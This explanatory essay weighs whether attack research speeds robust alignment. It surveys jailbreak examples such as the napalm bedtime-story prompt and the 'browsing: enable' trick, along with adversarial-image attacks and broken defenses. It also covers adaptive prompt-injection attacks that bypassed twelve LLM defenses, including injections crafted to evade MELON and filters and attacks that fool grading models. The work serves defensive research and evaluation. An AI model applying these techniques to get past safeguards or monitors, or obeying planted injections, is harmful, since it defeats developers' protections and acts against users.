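# Is attack research the fastest way to progress on robust alignment?

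## What robust alignment means and how an attack could help it

Robust alignment is the goal of building AI systems that behave as intended on every input they could receive, including inputs chosen to make them fail. Today's language models fall short of this goal. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and the refusals mostly hold as long as users ask plainly. Attack research mainly produces ways to make AI systems fail, or better ways to find failures. Defense research mainly produces ways to prevent, detect or limit those failures. Researchers disagree about how much an hour of attack research advances robust alignment compared with an hour of other work.

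Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described the basic failure to alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. OpenAI's GPT-4 declined to say how to end all humans, but there were countless other ways to ask a forbidden question, and many of them worked. In one favorite, the user said their mother used to read them the recipe for napalm to help them fall asleep. An input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse is usually called a jailbreak.

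The rewording takes little skill. Researchers at the Wharton School tested models from three leading laboratories and concluded that people can get past the safeguards with basic persuasion techniques, according to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (July 2026). *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reworded some of its harmful requests by running them through Google Translate into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. It gave the same translated requests to every model it tested, without tuning them to any, and found that a single standard wording understates how much safety depends on phrasing.

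### Average case and worst case

Machine translation produces rewordings blindly, whereas an attacker looks for the one that works. The difference has a precise form. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right response, $f(x)$ for the model's actual response, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the response gets worse. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from the quantity that machine learning ordinarily tries to make small, the expected loss over inputs drawn from some distribution $D$:

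$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is average-case behavior, and anyone can estimate it by drawing a few thousand inputs and taking the mean. For worst-case behavior, let an attacker replace each $x$ with whichever input does the most damage, out of a set $A(x)$ of allowed replacements, and only then take the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

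The expected loss and the expected maximum loss can differ greatly. Suppose each harmful request has a thousand equally likely wordings, and the model answers exactly one of them and refuses the rest. If a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as 0, the expected loss is 0.001 and the expected maximum loss is 1.

Random testing is a poor way to notice this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. Finding the maximum takes a deliberate search, such as an attack, which can only return a value at or below the true maximum. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall "obscurity", and a model with high obscurity has many failures that a given attack does not find. A successful attack therefore shows that a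 model can fail, but after an unsuccessful one we still don't know whether the model is sound or the attacker was weak.

The choice of the set $A(x)$ also matters. The mathematics comes from image classification, where an attacker changes a picture slightly to make a model misclassify it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. In Carlini's example, a model correctly labeled a picture of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence, then labeled it guacamole with 99 percent confidence after a change people can hardly see. Researchers usually limit $A(x)$ to images very close to the original, such as those in which no pixel changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. A change that small cannot turn a cat into something else, so the correct label stays the same.

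Text has no comparable limit. Instructions for a nerve agent are harmful whatever question elicited them, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that researchers almost always let the attacker send anything. Once $A(x)$ contains every possible string, the formula no longer depends on the original wording. For a given harmful goal, the maximum is 1 if any string gets the answer out of the model and 0 if none does, so it does little to distinguish between models that all have some weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

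Evaluators have therefore started measuring how hard a successful attack is to find. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one with their approach would cost more than $14,000. These costs are a reasonable proxy for robustness, but they depend on the attacker. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and for some models real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks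 tenfold.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, because without one the defense would be either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove, since an attacker with no limits might flip bits in the network's weights. The attacker's goal matters as much as their abilities. For example, someone hiding malware wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and has no interest in the opposite mistake. With language models, the user may be the attacker, as in a jailbreak, or the victim, as in prompt injection. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's interests.

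White-box attackers have the whole model, including its parameters, so they can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) splits black-box access further, by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities for each possible next word or only the finished text. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term gray-box for everything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. A model that is robust against white-box attackers is also robust against black-box ones, but a model that is robust against black-box attackers is not necessarily robust against white-box ones.

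How much to assume an attacker knows is an old question in cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Applied to machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow some secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot extract them by querying the model. They accept random numbers drawn afresh for every input, but not a single fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

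The principle implies that a defense should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against that particular defense. Static attacks are fixed, often come from an old dataset, and take no account of the defense being tested. Nasr and colleagues recall an early case in which developers tried to restrict a model by adding the line "browsing: disable" to its instructions, and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". A test built from older prompts would not have included that line, so the defense would have appeared to work. Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility", and NIST describes a history of defenses that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

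### Four routes from an attack to a better model

An attack can make systems safer only if someone acts on it. One use is to test a published defense. When someone attacks the defense within its stated threat model, other researchers learn whether to build on it. This doesn't immediately make any model more robust, but it can keep researchers from wasting work on a method that fails.

Attacks can also supply training data. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, pair them with the responses they want, and train the model on the pairs. They hope this will also help the model withstand attacks it wasn't trained on.

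An attack can also serve as a bug report. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes a method for stealing part of a language model through its programming interface for a few hundred dollars. Carlini told OpenAI, and the company changed the interface before he published.

Some attacks expose a whole class of flaws and so give grounds for a redesign. For his first research paper, Carlini and his future doctoral adviser studied popular Chrome extensions and found that more than half were vulnerable to attack. The developers fixed those specific vulnerabilities, but the two published anyway because other programmers would otherwise have kept making the same kind of mistake.

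### What "fastest" has to mean

Attack research is the fastest way forward if one more hour of it adds more robustness than an hour spent elsewhere, such as on building a new defense or installing a known one. Its past benefits, even if large, don't settle this. The comparison should count the time defenders spend turning an attack into a remedy and leave out any progress that would have happened anyway. For example, someone else independently discovered Carlini's model-stealing method and published it a week after he did. His work therefore made the method public about a week sooner, and its larger benefit was probably that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability before anyone published.

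The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, is no substitute for this calculation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tried to value attacks by what they do for the defender. They write $v(S)$ for the safety of a model after its defender has made use of a set $S$ of attacks, and borrow the Shapley value from game theory to share out the credit:

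$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{a_i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

The defender receives all $n$ attacks one at a time in some order $\pi$, and we measure how much safety rises when attack $a_i$ joins the attacks $P_i^{\pi}$ that came before it. The value of $a_i$ is the average of that rise over every possible order. An attack that exposes the same failure as an earlier one adds almost nothing, however well it works.

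In a simpler experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the small open model Llama-3-8B defensive examples built from one kind of attack at a time. They then compared the resulting safety with how often that attack had succeeded against the undefended model. The two rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.215. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model, but examples built from it produced the second-highest safety. Optimized suffixes, which are strings that a program searches for and appends to a request, succeeded most often but ranked seventh for resulting safety. The exact correlation deserves little weight because the study covered only ten kinds of attack and the defense here consisted of examples in the prompt, without retraining. But the results do show that an attack with a high success rate is not necessarily useful for defense.

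An attack result is worth the time spent on it if defenders learn something new from it, someone can act on it, and the remedy stops more than the reported attack. Any of these conditions can fail separately. FAR.AI found hundreds of working jailbreaks for the two weakest models on its leaderboard, but every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist, so the developers lacked those defenses and had little need for more discoveries. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without modification on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the developer had not fixed the weakness even though the information was available. A filter that blocks the napalm bedtime story but allows the same recipe in a film script stops only the reported attack. When an attack is used to test a defense, the remedy may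 simply be to drop that defense, which still counts if it steers people away from similar ones.

### The case for attack research and the whack-a-mole objection

Carlini defends attack research on the grounds that "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". To call a system robust is to claim that no attack on it works, and short of a proof, the only evidence for that is that capable people have tried hard to break it and failed. The inventors of a defense are badly placed to test it, because they have just spent months persuading themselves that it works. Few other people try. By his own count, Carlini has coauthored more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than the rest of the field combined. If that is right, attack work is scarce, and each hour of it directs many hours of defense work, since every team that builds on a broken method wastes its time. A determined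 adversary also provides an estimate of the worst case, which covers accidents as well as malice. Real attackers will search for flaws anyway, and defenders who don't search first will learn about the flaws from them.

The objection is that patching each reported attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge inside the model, so a patch blocks one path to it while ordinary language offers endless others. Image classification was an easier problem, with a precise definition of failure and automatic attacks that found failures reliably, yet Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers in ten years and very limited progress. For language models, Javier Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, judge that average-case robustness may be improving while the worst case has barely changed. Researchers already know that a determined user can break a language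 model, but Rando complains in a post on ICLR Blogposts that papers keep appearing that only slightly raise the success rate of attacks on a known weakness. Defenders learn little from these papers, and people who mean harm get working tools. Some of the jailbreaks that succeeded in FAR.AI's tests used parts from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. On this view, researchers should spend their time on defenses that do not depend on knowing the next attack.

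## Attacks as tests: broken defenses in image classification

Researchers have studied image classification more than any other part of machine learning security, so it offers the best record of what attacks achieve as tests. Testing should also be easy there, because attackers can find failures automatically.

### How a gradient attack works

"If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told his audience in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. To train a neural network, developers calculate the loss on a picture and the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each of the network's parameters increased. They use the gradient to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to increase the loss.

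The usual attack repeats a short cycle. The attacker runs the current picture $x_i$ through the model, calculates the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$, and computes the gradient. They then move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If any pixel is now further from its original value than the threat model allows, they pull it back to the limit. Then they start again from the new picture:

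$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big)$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ stands for pulling the pixels back. Researchers call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker moves up the gradient. The attack typically takes between a hundred and a few thousand rounds.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every picture and network they tried. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. Changes found by the search made it get every digit wrong, even though they were only about a sixteenth as large as the noise. A fair share of the altered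 pictures also fooled networks trained on different data.

Why can such small changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear model labels a picture "cat" when the total is above zero. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and let the attacker change each input by at most 8/255. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so that every change pushes the score down:

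$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96$$

Each input changes the score by only about 0.0003, but all the changes are in the same direction, so they add up. If the score is the log-odds of "cat", the model's probability of "cat" falls from 71 percent to 48 percent for a picture that started at 0.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights had a magnitude of exactly 0.01, choosing each direction by coin flip would typically shift the score by less than 0.02. The total shift from an attack also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so larger pictures are more vulnerable unless the weights shrink to match.

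Goodfellow and his coauthors argued that deep networks, although not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they altered images with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which they called the fast gradient sign method. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the handwritten digits altered this way, although the test allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its full range.

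### Detectors and obfuscated gradients

Few of the many defenses researchers proposed made models classify adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect these examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

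One of the ten defenses shows how much the success of an attack depends on whether the attacker takes the defense into account. Grosse and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with an extra class that meant "adversarial". When Carlini and Wagner attacked the original classifier as if they didn't know about the retrained one, the retrained one flagged 98.5 percent of their attempts. When they attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only about 10 percent larger.

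A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018. It covered defenses whose inventors claimed robustness against white-box attackers, excluding those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

They named the effect obfuscated gradients. A gradient attack uses the local slope of the loss to find changes to the picture that increase the loss. If a defense makes the slope flat, wrong or random, the attacker can't tell which changes to make. Adversarial examples still exist, as close to the original picture as before, but the standard attack no longer finds them. The inventor of the defense then sees an attack fail and reports that the model is robust.

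Defenses can make gradients useless in several ways. The simplest is rounding, as in the "thermometer encoding" proposed by Buckman and colleagues, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the gradient there is zero. Other defenses crop or rescale the picture at random, and a gradient computed for one random version is a poor guide to the next. In defenses that process the picture through many repeated steps, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to be useful.

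Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each. For rounding, they ran the defense unchanged when calculating the model's answer, but used a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. If a filter $g$ returns a picture close to the one it received, the substitute can simply be a function that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_x f(x)\ \text{ evaluated at }\ g(x)$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces adversarial examples. Against randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over several random draws, and ten were enough for one defense. For long chains of processing, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable whose gradient was usable.

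Buckman and colleagues' own attack had left a model using thermometer encoding with 50 percent accuracy, and the new attack reduced that to zero. They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30 percent, whereas a model with adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent. So the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model had trained against an attack too weak to find its real failures. The two defenses that survived the full evaluation both used adversarial training, and the better one still had only 47 percent accuracy under attack.

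Athalye and colleagues also published warning signs of obfuscated gradients. A one-step attack, for example, should not beat one that takes many steps, and an attacker who can't see the gradient should not beat one who can. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and an attack allowed unlimited changes should always succeed. When a stronger attacker does worse, the attack is malfunctioning. These signs were useful, but some researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs don't cover every case of obfuscation, so a defense can show none of them and still be weak.

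### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The broken defenses changed how people tested new ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses that inventors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to see whether the better testing had produced better defenses, and broke all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen groups of inventors replied, and all confirmed the results.

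Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give an estimate of how many defenses fail in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the results, and they expected at least one defense to hold. "Broken" here means that accuracy fell well below the reported figure, not always to zero.

Yin and colleagues proposed a defense that paired an ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each label. To succeed, an attacker had to make the classifier choose a wrong label and make the detector for that same label accept the image. Their testing looked exemplary and included an adaptive attack, but the attack raised the scores of wrong-label detectors without regard to which label the classifier had chosen. It therefore used much of its small allowance of pixel changes on detectors that didn't matter. Tramèr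 and colleagues aimed at one wrong label at a time, and accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. They broke all thirteen defenses with existing techniques, by choosing better what to maximize and how.

Designing an attack by hand for every defense takes expertise that most teams lack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, so obfuscating gradients doesn't stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

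Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that involved no randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy under attack than the model's developers had reported, and for the other its figure was only 0.03 percentage points higher. The gap was over 10 points for thirteen models and over 30 points for eight of them. Complete failures were common enough to make any single claim hard to trust, but most of the reported figures were off by less than 10 points.

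By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defended models with their AutoAttack scores, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But a standard test like this is limited, because for any fixed attack someone can construct a weak defense that stops it. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses that they had broken completely by hand. Croce and Hein themselves proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defense should pass.

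### The one-character break

In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini played a recording of himself breaking a recently published defense. The defended classifier labeled 92 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack should lower accuracy, so he changed one character in the code to make it follow the gradient in the opposite direction. Accuracy then fell to about 5 percent.

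The defense was Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, which filters noise out of a picture before classifying it. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, had accepted the paper for 2024. Carlini (2024) recounts in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the minus sign was the fourth break. In the original code, Diallo and Patras had replaced the filter's gradient with the kind of substitute that works against rounding. The filter already had a usable gradient, so the substitute only weakened their attack. Carlini removed it by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent.

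Diallo and Patras acknowledged this and released a version that rounded the pixels. A bug in its rounding function made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. After Carlini broke that version on CIFAR-10, they released a third, in which rounding made the gradient exactly zero. He switched the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and back on for the final measurement, and accuracy was again 0 percent. The fourth version had no rounding, and reversing the attack's direction cut its accuracy to 4 percent, about a month after the exchange began.

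The original paper passed the conference's peer review with results that could not be right. It reported about 93 percent accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain gray square. GPT-4 spotted this problem when Carlini gave it a screenshot of the paper and a published checklist for evaluating defenses.

Diallo and Patras replied that even when a figure is impossible in theory, no particular attack is guaranteed to find the failures. That is true, but in saying so they conceded that their figure measured the attacks and not the model. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each picture, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work.

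### Why defenders kept failing an easy test

In ordinary machine learning, a bug usually makes results worse, so developers go looking for it, but a bug in the attack used for a robustness test makes the defense look better. The defense's inventors already believe in it, so they have little reason to look further. This is probably the main reason these tests go wrong so often, even though they are easy in principle.

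The bug can be as small as one missing step. Hu and colleagues, whose defense was one of the thirteen in the 2020 study, had written their own version of PGD and left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. When a classifier is very confident, its gradient can be a hundred thousand times smaller than when it is unsure, so without the sign the attack hardly changes the pixels. The attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with one loss function and 32 percent of the time with another, though the two normally differ by a few points. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the gap, read the code and found the cause. Their own attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

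Incentives made this worse. Carlini (2020) pointed out in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. He did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Thorough testing takes time, and nobody required it. Each major machine learning conference was also receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, more than the few experts could review, so some papers with broken defenses were accepted by luck. Reviewers preferred sweeping claims, and Carlini knew of good papers that defended against a more restricted attacker and never got into a conference.

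Carlini and colleagues published a detailed guide to testing defenses in 2019, with a checklist of common errors, but it helped less than they had hoped. Croce and Hein found that even teams who tried to follow it could get wrong robustness figures, because someone still had to tune the attack by hand for each new defense.

### What the tests achieved

The clearest achievement of these attacks was to separate good ideas from bad ones. In Croce and Hein's main comparison of CIFAR-10 models, the two with the highest reported robustness had claimed 68.7 and 66.9 percent accuracy under attack. AutoAttack cut these to 36.5 and 26.9 percent, below the 44 percent of a plain adversarially trained model from 2018. The model with the third-highest reported figure, 62.5 percent, kept 59.5 percent, the highest in the comparison. A team that used the published figures to choose which model to build on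 would have picked a weaker one.

Carlini and three colleagues spent only two months on the thirteen defenses, and in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he said he could judge a new image defense in two days. Such attacks can save other teams far more time than they take, but only if those teams act on the results. Diallo and Patras compared their defense, Sabre, with ME-Net, a similar filter that Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020. According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras knew about the break but did not mention it in their paper or try similar attacks on Sabre.

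The tests did not produce a robust classifier. Even the best model in the 2020 comparison mislabeled two in five pictures under attack. The top models got their robustness from adversarial training, in some cases with extra data, and progress on the leaderboard later slowed. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes in an image as "largely unsolved to this day" and add that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor.

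*Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini's slides for a 2019 talk, compares what different fields count as a failure. Cryptographers aim for a system that an attacker breaks with a probability of $2^{-128}$, and they consider it broken if the probability is $2^{-127}$. In machine learning, a defense that an attacker beats half the time counts as a success, and "broken" means that the attacker wins every time.

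Defenders of attack research reply that progress should be measured by what the field learns rather than by robustness gained. Carlini made this case in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, arguing that each round of broken defenses up to 2018 had taught the field something, such as how defenses can mask gradients, why the choice of what to maximize matters, and how adversarial examples transfer between models. On this view, the field is better off knowing that its defenses fail, because it won't build on them or trust them in products. That seems right, though the benefit went mostly to researchers. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses they broke.

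The same measure counts against the later attacks. Carlini's list of lessons had only question marks for 2019. After breaking the thirteen defenses the next year, Carlini wrote that they had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones and that their failures offered no "new deep lesson". Those attacks still corrected thirteen published claims, but researchers had known about the underlying mistakes for at least two years.

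## Attacks as tests: broken defenses for language models

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense for image classifiers tested it with adaptive attacks. This habit did not carry over to language models, where most people who proposed defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection tested them on fixed sets of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing was in a worse state for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security, 2026), they bypassed all twelve defenses they tested, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the twelve, their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

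Two members of the team had worked on defenses that it broke. Sander Schulhoff had written up Prompt Sandwiching, and Chawin Sitawarin had coauthored StruQ.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

The attacks all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it brings the defended system to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising, and uses them to change how it writes the next batch. Projected gradient descent on images follows the same steps, but relies almost entirely on the gradient. Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of the loop, and they consider a defense not robust if it fails against any one of them.

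Gradient-based attacks require access to the model's parameters. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to guess which word swaps would make the attacker's desired answer more likely, then tries many of them. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for text and used them on only one defense.

Attackers who use reinforcement learning train a second language model to write the attacks. In each session, the attacking model made five attempts and received the defended system's answer and a score after each one. The team ran 32 sessions per target and adjusted the attacking model's parameters to favor whatever had scored well. The attacking model had no safety training, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Against a defense called Data Sentinel, it made almost no progress at first, then found a few attempts that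 partly worked and quickly refined them.

Search attackers build up a pool of past attempts without changing the attacking model's parameters. A program drew attempts from the pool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new variants, and another model commented on the results and rated them from 1 to 10. The ratings showed which failures had come close; with only a yes or no, the search would have amounted to guessing. The pool also kept attempts of different lengths and kinds so that the search didn't settle on one idea too early. Each search could send up to 800 queries, but against defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 14 and 46, depending on the defense.

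The last kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they wrote injections, watched the agent's actions and revised them. Shorter successful injections scored higher, which gave people a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

### The twelve defenses

Most tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated email, calendars and chat while an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The table's AgentDojo results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The "weaker attacks" column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack, or the inventors' own result where marked. For the three defenses marked with a dash, the team used other benchmarks.

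| Type | Defense | How it is meant to work | Weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a text optimized to block jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers | – | 100% |
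| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 2% (inventors) | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Same (a Google product) | 28% | 90% |
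| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | Almost no missed attacks (inventors) | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. But the reasons for failure are fairly clear. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rest on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from the user's task. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish that task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help. Attacks on the training-based defenses mostly imitated instructions from the system's operator.

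Many successful injections were hard to filter because they looked like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text, and some filters already blocked too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter but only 39 percent with the Protect AI or PIGuard filter. MELON runs the agent twice, with and without the user's request, and detects an injection if it causes the same action in both runs. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and these succeeded 95 percent of the time against the open model Llama-3.3 70B.

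With no defense, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every static AgentDojo attack, but the search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. A useless defense added to this model would therefore have appeared to stop every attack in a static test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found that adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defense it tested.

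A defense described as "broken" can still reduce an attack's success rate. The search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75 percent to 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat these combinations too, but they didn't test this. They ran one search per scenario, and results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

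They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve breaks are therefore strong evidence about defenses that rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack, but provide little evidence about defenses that restrict what the agent can do.

### People against automated search

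People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them within 800 queries, and people collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario, while the search attempted each one once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

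So the search did roughly as well as a strong individual, and the crowd's advantage probably came from the variety of what people tried. A similar effect appears when the attackers are language models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

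The competition also compared defended and undefended agents, without telling contestants which was which. In the PromptGuard challenge, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.3 percent against the same model with no defense. MELON did better, cutting the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. These figures are rough, because each comparison used a single scenario and contestants often resubmitted texts that had worked. Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON, so a defense that makes success rare can still fail the worst-case test.

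### Why language models are harder to test

In the image tests, a short program could find failures more reliably than any person could. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, the original version of a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), explains why this changed. One reason is that success is harder to define. Anyone can check whether a classifier labeled a cat as guacamole, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and most people cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some harmful outputs don't reveal a weakness, because a user who supplies a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

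Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model makes errors. Many automated graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool the grader along with the target, so that a real success is recorded as a failure. If a defense filters answers with the same model that researchers use to grade them, it gets a perfect score because the filter has already removed every answer the grader would mark as harmful.

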